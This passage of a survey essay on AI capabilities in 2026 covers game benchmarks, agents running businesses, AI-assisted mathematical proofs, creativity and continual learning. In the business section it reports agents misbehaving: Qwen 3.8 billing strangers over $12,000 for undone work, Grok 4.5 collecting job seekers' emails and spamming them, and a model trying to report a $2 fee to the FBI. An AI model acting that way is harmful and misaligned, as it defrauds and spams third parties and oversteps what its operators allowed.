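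Critics reply that the software supplied much of the ability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning was set to "none", far more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. In the standard harness, the model has to choose its own notes, and deciding what to write down is part of learning a game. The foundation still thinks a truly general AI should succeed with that harness.

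The gain in Constantin's striking comparison probably came from a better record of earlier play, because with reasoning off there should be little private reasoning to preserve. The model still had to work out which rule explained what had happened and what to do next, so the comparison doesn't show that the adapter was doing the thinking. It is also hard to credit the adapter with most of the progress since spring, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of help and scored 38.3%, about 60 points less than Astra. The two models played different sets of games, which ARC Prize says may differ in difficulty, but it normally expects scores on the two sets to be within 15 points of each other. Scores in the standard harness also rose, from 0.5% to 81.2% in under nine months. The Decoder reported in July that the foundation attributed Opus 5's part of that rise to stronger logical reasoning.

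Other harnesses do supply ability. Researchers at Duke University wrote one after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that a harness can contain a person's strategy, which fails when the game changes. It also took the first result as proof that models could see the games well enough, since Opus needed only the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception limits scores more than planning does. Both could be right about different games, because success in one game doesn't show that a model can interpret the picture in another.

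*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for the offline contest. The system falls between the two kinds of harness and runs an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours. The model tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games, although Frieder designed it for this contest. Frieder attributes the result to many small design and training choices rather than any single one.

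The disagreement matters less to the question of a plateau than it might seem. Sufficiency allows LLMs to have harnesses, so a general harness that works on games its designers never saw is a fair extension, but one that needs a person to add a new strategy for each game is not, because the person is doing part of the work.

These results count against Carlini's suggestion that LLMs might never learn a new board game just by reading its rules, because Astra learned new video games without any rules to read. But the 25 public games had been available for months, and developers could have trained models on many imitations of them, as the foundation suspects they did with its earlier tests. The private games use mostly different rules, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

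The foundation doesn't consider Astra's result proof of general intelligence, because the games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether models can invent new ideas.

### Running a business

Businesses have neither fixed rules nor a guaranteed way to win. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run companies, began with a simulation called Vending-Bench in February 2025. A model received $500 and a vending machine, found suppliers by email, set prices and paid a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,200 at the end, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had runs that failed after it forgot an order or misread a delivery date. In one, the model tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In a harder version that November, Gemini 3 Pro came first with about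 $5,500 after a simulated year. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could have made about $63,000.

Real customers are less predictable than simulated ones, which follow formulas. In April 2026 Andon Labs put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with a budget of $21,000 and human baristas who took its orders through a messaging app. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent arranged electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor tables. But it also bought canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the café to sell sandwiches. In about a month, the café spent more than $16,000 and took in $5,700 in sales. Some of the spending went to setup, so an early loss was not surprising.

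Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the agent forgot old orders once they dropped out of its context window. That is plausible, and better records could fix it. But the original Vending-Bench study found no clear link between a model's failures and when its context filled up, so memory may not be the whole problem.

Other agents have struggled to find customers. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent that ran a live phone app for 24 hours with $350 and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. It made useful changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

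The company then gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and told them to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that none earned anything. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Almost all the agents spent most of their time paused, one for more than 40 hours in a row. The instruction to maximize earnings may have encouraged the dishonesty, but an employer would not excuse it.

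In December Andon Labs published results for three of the newest models. Each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account, a website and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required a product that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses' products included messages from Santa, translations and funeral programmes. All 15 businesses lost money. The totals below come from the figures for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

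| Model | Sales | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

All three models lost money, and Astra came first because it spent the least. A model that spent nothing would have beaten them all. Claude came second but was the only one to make more than one sale, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is the best strategist. The losses also don't show that people would have done better, since few new companies make a profit in just over three days and Andon Labs reported no human comparison. The same version of Astra had just scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at an unfamiliar game doesn't guarantee quick success at finding customers.

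Optimists can take more encouragement from a longer trial, in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office from the spring of 2025. The shop lost money in the first month, partly because Claude gave staff discounts and sold metal cubes for less than they cost. By December, with newer models and better tools, the shop had few loss-making weeks. But it sold snacks and novelties to a friendly office and faced little competition.

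### Strategies that take years

There is almost no evidence on whether an LLM can devise a strategy that takes years to succeed or fail, such as entering a new industry or rebuilding a failing company. Developers replace their leading models every few months, so no model has been in use long enough for such a strategy to succeed or fail.

A tester could avoid the wait for results by using an old business case, giving a model the facts a company had in 2005 and asking what the company should do. But the model has probably read what happened next, and hiding the names helps only if it can't recognise the company from the details. Even then, nobody knows how a strategy the company didn't choose would have turned out.

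Luck makes the problem worse. If companies run by people succeeded half the time and companies run by a model succeeded 60% of the time, a researcher would need nearly 400 companies of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If each company took five years to succeed or fail, a trial that began today would end in December 2031, and its results would apply to a model that the developer had probably withdrawn years earlier.

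## Creativity and original ideas

Carlini's list of things LLMs might never do included generating new knowledge. Many critics would call this ability creativity, but that word covers several abilities. One is combining known ideas in a new way, as the first person to put wheels on a suitcase did. Another is solving a problem that others have posed but failed to solve. The rarest is thinking of a question or concept that nobody had thought of before, such as probability or natural selection. By December 2026, LLMs had a very strong record of combining ideas and solving posed problems in mathematics, but almost no record of asking important new questions.

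### The mathematical results of 2026

Early in 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was a good baseline for what the best models could do. In June, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' own research. The best model scored six out of ten, and *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that AI still fell short of top mathematicians.

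AI solved much harder problems within months. In September OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations for a flowing liquid can break down by giving an infinite speed at some point. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, writes that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours but had earlier human research to build on. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe a heated dispute over how to divide the credit.

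In October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

The Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November, as was an old question about how quickly matrices, which are square tables of numbers, can be multiplied. The school method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and later researchers slowly lowered the exponent to about 2.37. OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in October, and a proof in November that no method can have a lower one. Many experts had expected the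 answer to be 2. The proof required a general argument, because constructing more methods, as OpenAI had done in October, could never show that a faster one doesn't exist.

Recent results in mathematics don't fit the earlier suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding examples. In August, Gangloff (2026) had observed in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* that the best-known discoveries by AI search systems were nearly all constructions or improved bounds. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues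 found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release.

Lists of successes can mislead because, as the mathematician Terence Tao complains in a quote in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, companies announce successes but not failures. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems in advance and gave each of five models $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none. This shows that models still fail at most open problems on a small budget. But mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems, so even two successes are well beyond what most experts could manage.

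### What is new in the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that every zero of this function, apart from some trivial ones, has a real part of exactly 1/2. Each zero makes the number of primes below x differ from its expected value by an amount that grows roughly like x^b, where b is the zero's real part. If b is never more than 1/2, the expected number of primes below 10^16 is off by something like 10^8. One of OpenAI's October papers had already ruled out zeros with a real part above 7/8, which still allowed an error of about 10^14.

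*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof by Levent Alpöge and Claude into three steps:

1. Certain weighted sums over the primes never rise much above x^(1/2) on some very long stretches of numbers, each running from Y to Y^1.5, and there are such stretches however large Y has to be.
2. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would push the sums over that limit somewhere in one of these stretches, so no such zero exists.
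3. Zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line at 1/2. A zero to the left of the line would need a partner to the right, so every zero must be on the line.

Mathematicians already understood the methods in the last two steps well. The new work is in the bound on the sums, which is based on a method Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a simpler related problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a tenfold zero, there can be at most 100 solutions. The method is hard to apply to ordinary primes because it uses derivatives to show whether a zero is repeated, and there is no obvious way to take the derivative of a whole number.

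Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in theta lifts, a decades-old construction that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift imitates one repeat of a zero, and Claude suggested chaining about √x lifts together, or a hundred million for x = 10^16. Alpöge chose the problem and the rough approach, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

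The proof therefore combines an old strategy with old tools, on an extraordinary scale, to solve a problem posed in 1859. It may also contain a new concept, but this is hard to judge because the proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, software that checks proofs. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed with two separate checking programs that the proof is valid, but Rubinstein's draft explanation for human readers is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen hypotheses without a full proof.

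De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a proof nobody can understand isn't a proof. The theorem is true whether or not the code counts as a proof, but they are right that an idea hidden in the code does little for mathematics until someone explains it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's 372 papers could use them to do all sorts of new things.

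The results that people have read closely look similar. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the 7/8 result. The result introduces a new technique for sifting primes, yet Leech and colleagues note that the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in two of OpenAI's solutions, which he called "deeply creative". The trick replaces a smooth shape with a looser object from another branch of mathematics, and Sauer was stunned to see it work on two unrelated problems. He added that human mathematicians, too, are said to have only a few tricks that they reuse.

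### Asking new questions

The philosopher Toby Ord does not think proof is the most important part of mathematics. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (Ord, 2026), he points out that calculators took over arithmetic and software took over much of algebra without ending mathematics. He expects AI to take over proof in the same way, leaving people to choose questions and found new fields.

In mathematics, choosing a question can be more than half the work. A yes-or-no question contains all the information in the resulting theorem except one bit, the answer. There are also more possible one-line mathematical statements than particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by going through them all. New fields are even rarer than interesting statements. Ord thinks someone could have explained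 the key ideas of higher-dimensional, curved and fractal geometry to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years.

Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI will be able to do this, and that it might learn to very quickly. He wrote in August, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, but neither affects his point, because both questions were already famous.

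His argument about the number of possible statements is less convincing. There are far more possible 199-page proofs than possible one-line questions, yet a model found the 199-page 7/8 proof without trying them all. Anyone who writes a long proof also has to pose many smaller questions by deciding which intermediate results to aim for, and models can evidently do that. The bigger difference is in how soon feedback comes. An intermediate result is known to be useful once the theorem follows from it, but it may take decades to find out whether a new field was worth founding.

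Gangloff argues that some kinds of invention may be out of reach for today's models in principle. Alan Turing's most important step in 1936 was to see that a clerk following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object. An AI search system can score thousands of candidates, but someone has to tell it what kind of thing to look for. Gangloff admits that this conclusion depends on an unproved premise, that current models only recombine what they have learned. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion doesn't easily follow, because mathematicians define every new concept using older ones. A group, the concept behind Évariste Galois's theory of equations, is a set with one operation that obeys a few simple rules. A program that recombined old terms could easily produce that definition, but it might have no reason to pick it out from millions of others as worth naming.

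### Zahavy's argument about new theories

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a bolder claim about physics in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He distinguishes deduction, which applies a rule to a case, from induction, which draws a rule from many cases, and abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising. He thinks LLMs have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap that leads to a new theory.

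Zahavy's example is general relativity. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable to someone in a closed box. Hardly any data suggested this, because Newton's theory fitted the observations extremely well, apart from a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy grants that an LLM could plausibly derive the rest of the theory if given Einstein's starting principles. But he thinks a machine could find those principles itself only if it had a simulated world in which to try things out, much as Einstein imagined riding in an accelerating lift.

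However, Zahavy also says an AI could plausibly notice that Newton's absolute time contradicts the theory of light. A contradiction is an error signal too, and finding one takes no new data. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) describes a case in which a contradiction inside a mathematical theory led someone to a new hypothesis without any physical experience. This suggests that a body or a simulation helps but isn't always necessary.

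Researchers have so far tested the claim only in part. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) found that several models could abandon an obvious answer when the stated constraints ruled it out. Unlike Einstein, however, the models did not have to find the constraints themselves. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) cites Google's Co-Scientist, a system that has generated scientific hypotheses. Laboratories later confirmed some of their predictions. Nobody had given the system these explanations, so they are evidence against a complete inability to make abductive leaps, but explaining a result within existing science is a much smaller step than replacing Newton's theory. A more direct test would be to train a model only on text written before 1907 and see whether it could find Einstein's principle. A failure would be ambiguous, because the model would have far less training text than today's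 LLMs.

The best reply to both Ord and Zahavy is that some very hard problems have been solved anyway. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other result, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That makes it harder to argue, as one could after earlier successes, that AI was only solving famous problems that happened to suit it. A week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one around 2035. Either models can make conceptual leaps, or fewer great problems depend on such leaps than people thought. Still, unlike Einstein, Claude and Alpöge had an exact statement to prove, already written down by mathematicians, and a tool, Lean, that could confirm when the proof was complete.

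### Research ideas, before and after testing

The best-known controlled comparison of human and AI research ideas used a much older model. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford asked 49 experts in language technology for research proposals and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others on the same topics. They rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style so that reviewers couldn't easily tell who had written them. The 79 expert reviewers gave the model's ideas an average novelty score of 5.64 on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility.

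The team then had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea, which took each of them more than 100 hours, and new reviewers rated the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. So a proposal can seem exciting and still lead to a weak project. It can also seem new only because the reviewer hasn't seen the original. In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents, and the experts judged that 24% copied or borrowed heavily from existing work.

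Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out before the first reasoning models, so these results are weak evidence about the models of December 2026. The more recent evidence, such as the useless AI tests that models proposed to METR in 2026, is more limited but supports the same conclusion.

### Stories, poems and jokes

Experts and ordinary readers have judged machine writing differently. In 2023 Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had creative-writing experts judge short stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude against stories from *The New Yorker*, using 14 tests of qualities such as originality. The magazine's stories passed three to ten times as many tests as the models' stories. A year later Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed ordinary readers poems by ten famous poets along with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. The readers could not reliably tell them apart and rated the imitations higher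 on average, perhaps because these were easier to understand.

In a later, closer contest, Chakrabarty and other colleagues asked 28 graduates of writing programmes and several LLMs from 2024 to imitate the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. Then 28 experts and 131 other readers chose between pairs of passages without knowing who wrote them. When the models had only instructions and examples, the experts chose the human passage 82.7% of the time. After the researchers trained GPT-4o on an author's complete works, the experts chose the machine's passage 62% of the time. The other readers preferred the machine's passages in both cases. This is impressive, but the passages were short and the task was imitation, so it doesn't show that a model could write a good novel or develop its own style.

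Results for humour are similar. Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz found in 2024 that ChatGPT 3.5 was funnier than 63% to 87% of human participants, who were not comedians, depending on the kind of joke. Its satirical headlines did about as well as those from *The Onion*. Another 2024 study, based on millions of entries to *The New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest, found that GPT-4 and Claude still did worse than the best human entrants. All of these models are at least two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of whether the newest ones have caught up with the best human writers.

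### Sameness

A model can write a good joke but produce little variety over many attempts. In 2023 Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and more than 90% of the answers were variations on the same 25 jokes. In Si's study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 rough research ideas for each topic, but only about 200 per topic were distinct.

Different models also give similar answers. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues compared more than 70 models on open-ended requests. When they asked 25 of them for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. People who use a model can pick up its habits too. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, writers who could get ideas from GPT-4 wrote stories that readers rated as more creative than those of writers working alone, but the stories were also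 more alike.

Readers who rate one story at a time cannot detect this repetition. Most individual writers also repeat themselves, so a repetitive model may still match any one of them. But its stories vary less than those of a thousand different writers, which is the fairer comparison when a single model writes for hundreds of millions of people.

### Why taste is hard to train

With no automatic check for a good story, developers have to rely on human preferences. They train a second model to predict which of two answers people will choose, and its prediction serves as the reward r in further training. In the standard method, the ideal result is

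new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β controls how far the model may move from its pretrained habits. Suppose two opening lines are equally likely at first, but raters slightly prefer the more familiar one, which gets a reward 0.2 higher. If β is 0.05, training multiplies its relative chance by e^4, or about 55. The model will now use the familiar line 98% of the time, although raters barely preferred it.

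Jiayi Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that raters tend to favour familiar text, even when the answers are otherwise equally good. They also found that asking the model for several answers, along with the probability of each, partly restored variety. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by their measure, so the model still retains some of the variety from pretraining.

Averaging ratings also hides disagreement. If 60% of raters prefer a conventional story and 40% love a strange one, a model trained to please the typical rater will write the conventional story every time. Developers could instead train on the choices of a few excellent editors, but editors work slowly and disagree with each other, and a model can learn to exploit any judge's mistakes. Training GPT-4o on complete books worked better because the books showed what each author's good writing looked like, but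 that method only works for styles that already exist.

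## Learning on the job

A new writer at a magazine may not know the editor's taste, but after a few months of corrections her drafts need fewer changes. An LLM given the same corrections usually starts its next job with its parameters unchanged. Many sceptics now consider this the most important gap between models and people, because someone who learns quickly doesn't need to know a job in advance. A model that could learn continually, gaining lasting skill from experience after training, might pick up its other missing skills by itself.

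In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel explained why he still hired people for work that models seemed able to do. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building LLM tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what his audience liked, but he could only give a model longer instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next student, who has never played.

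Models improved enormously over the next 17 months, and Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030, but his complaint stayed the same. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, said of GPT-6 that it "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". (The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, including Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.)

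This is one employer's experience, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed the diagnosis in a reply to the 2025 essay. He thought some extra training would probably fix the problems with Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet made such training easy for customers. He added that in most useful work, models failed for other reasons, such as getting confused.

### One month in the same job

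Suppose a company hires a bookkeeper called Maya and gives an LLM agent the same invoices. On the first morning, the manager tells both that a Danish supplier quotes its prices before tax. Maya remembers this. The agent has it in its context window and may apply it more consistently than she does.

But the context window fills up. At 250 words a minute, a person reads 2.4 million words in 160 working hours, or about 3.2 million tokens, while leading models in early 2026 had windows of about a million tokens. In the second week, then, the harness has to replace the older part of the record with a summary. If the summary keeps a rule but omits the reason for it, the model may later undo the rule because it looks like a mistake. Patel had this problem with the programming agent Claude Code, which often undid hard-won improvements once its summary no longer included the explanation.

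The harness can also save notes in files and search them when needed, which engineers call retrieval. When the Danish supplier sends another invoice in the third week, a search for its name finds the right note. Then a new Norwegian supplier sends an invoice that also leaves out the tax. Maya thinks the total looks low and asks about it. The model searches for the Norwegian company's name, finds nothing and pays the wrong amount. A better search would have found the Danish note, but the model first had to detect that something might be wrong.

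By the end of the month Maya has handled 2,000 invoices and can spot a doubtful one at a glance. She can't fully explain how, so nobody can put this tacit knowledge in a note. An engineer could give the model something similar by training it further on the same invoices and the manager's corrections. This changes the model's parameters, also called weights. The model then no longer needs a note about the Danish supplier and is more likely to catch the Norwegian invoice.

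Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, compared the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context window to working memory. In the same interview, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Patel put numbers on the difference for a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. If each weight takes 16 bits, training left behind

70 billion weights × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion training tokens = 0.07 bits per token.

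While the model is running, it stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much. That ratio overstates how much more the model learns from its context, because 17 bits are enough to identify a token and most of the 320 kilobytes are intermediate results. Long contexts are still expensive because they need so much memory. A million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes for each user.

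### Why new training can erase old skills

Changing the weights also has a drawback, because the same weights contribute to many skills. For example, suppose a tiny network has two weights, a and b. It multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. Both weights start at 1. The network has learned one example, in which the inputs 1 and 1 should give 2. An engineer then trains it on a new example, in which the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3.

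The network currently gives 1 for the new example. The second input is 0, so changing b would have no effect, and training instead raises a to 3. The new answer is right, but the old example now gives 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The values a = 3 and b = −1 get both examples right, and training on the two together would have found them, but training on the new example alone left b at 1.

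Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the effect in 1989 with a network that learned to add 1 to other numbers, then forgot how while learning to add 2. Developers of LLMs avoid this by mixing old material with new and training on large batches. This is hard for a single employer, who has a small stream of examples and usually no access to the original training data. Another method freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The original model still works when the adapter is off, but the adapter can forget what it learned earlier.

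Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to solve this problem. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He would let each weight change at its own speed, so that most barely move when a new example arrives. He would also keep adding random units to the network and keep the useful ones. In the tiny network, a new unit that responded only to the second example could supply the missing 2 without changing a or b.

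The best published evidence for part of this plan is a 2024 experiment in which Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained an ordinary network on 2,000 image-sorting tasks in a row. The network's accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the end, because it gradually lost the ability to learn. Adding fresh random units prevented the decline. But the experiment tested how well networks learn new tasks, not how well they remember old ones, and the networks were tiny compared with an LLM.

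### The criticisms of 2025

Sutton objects to how LLMs learn as well as to their forgetting. In Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton argues that pretraining shows a model what a person did in some situation but never what happened as a result. An animal predicts what will follow its action, sees what does, and adjusts. An LLM predicts what it should say next, so in his view nothing unexpected in a conversation can cause it to change. He adds that an LLM has no goal, and therefore no standard for judging one reply better than another. He therefore rejects the common plan of starting with an LLM and then letting it learn from experience. He expects this plan to end in another bitter lesson, because researchers become attached to the human knowledge they start with.

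Patel replied that a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems does have a goal, and that it succeeds often enough to learn only because it was first trained by imitation. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known, whereas the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but were not a dead end for civilisation.

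Sutton is right that a deployed model's weights don't change when it is wrong. His claim that unexpected events don't change its behaviour no longer holds, since GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by acting and keeping notes on the results. His position also looks less absolute in 2026. He and Javed don't object to pretraining itself, and Javed says their main disagreement with other developers is that models stop learning after it. But they think fixing this requires training a new model from scratch, because it has to learn how to learn while it acquires knowledge. If such a model began with text and used a transformer, people could reasonably argue over whether it was still an LLM.

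Karpathy is more optimistic about LLMs as a starting point. He calls the problems "tractable", but in October 2025 he expected solving them to take about a decade. He suggests that people build up context during the day and turn some of it into lasting changes in the brain while they sleep, and that LLMs have no equivalent. He had just written a small chatbot program with his own method for synchronising several chips. Coding agents kept trying to replace his method with the standard one, because they had seen so much ordinary code. He also finds reinforcement learning wasteful, because it rewards even the detours in a successful attempt, while a person would review which steps had helped.

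Ilya Sutskever thinks the underlying weakness of models is that they generalise far worse than people. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he describes a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Sutskever therefore imagines superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. He thinks a better learning method exists, since people have one, but he declined to describe his ideas about it.

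### A score of zero for memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests the complaint about memory as part of a broader measure of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as matching a well-educated adult's mental abilities, which it divides into ten areas worth 10% each, based on tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 57%, but both scored zero for storing long-term memories. Tasks in that area include recalling the name of someone met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week.

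The total doesn't show how much a zero in one area matters. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system with 90% for speed and nothing for memory still earns nine points from the two. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) suggests a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, so that strength in one area cannot make up for total failure in another. On the related skill of retrieving memories, GPT-5 scored 67 out of 100 for fluency and 0 for avoiding invented facts. The ordinary average of these scores is 33.5, and the paper's geometric mean is 0.1.

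A score of zero also depends on what counts as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues treat long contexts and retrieval as "capability contortions" that hide the lack of real storage. That makes sense in a test of the model alone, but Maya is allowed a notebook, and the sufficiency claim covers a model with a harness. An employer would care more about whether the model and its files together do better work in June than in January.

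As of August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Hiscott judged that only memory storage needed a breakthrough, one comparable in size to the first reasoning models. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and later said that newer models had made him more confident. The consultancy Forrester used its own criteria in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026). It credited Astra with teaching itself within a session, but noted that "the learning dies with the run".

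### How much practice people and models need

Data efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training small language models, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. Sutskever repeats a remark that a teenager needs ten hours of practice to learn to drive. The blog post *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives a more realistic figure of a few dozen hours. Forty hours at 30 miles an hour is 1,200 miles, whereas Waymo's cars had covered about 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020, before the company opened its driverless service to the general public. Greenblatt puts the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations, compared with just under 10^26 for a large Claude model of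 2026.

| | Person | Machine | Machine ÷ person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words met in childhood or pretraining | 100 million | 11 trillion | 110,000 |
| Miles driven before going solo | 1,200 | 20 million | 17,000 |
| Computation | 3 × 10^23 | 10^26 | 300 |
| Moves to finish a level of a new game (ARC-AGI-3) | 1 | About 0.5 | 0.5 |

These comparisons are rough. Waymo drove many of its miles to test its cars rather than train them, and those cars are not LLMs. The last row differs from the others because it starts with a trained model and measures learning within a context. Models need vast amounts of data to change their weights usefully, but once trained they can learn some things from very little.

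One reply to the first three rows is that people had a head start. Karpathy calls pretraining a "crappy evolution" and compares what a model gains from it to inborn abilities, such as a newborn zebra's running. If Erdil's argument about the genome is right, people mostly inherit a way of learning. Childhood is also part of the head start, since Maya arrives with more than twenty years of experience and the teenage driver has been watching cars since infancy.

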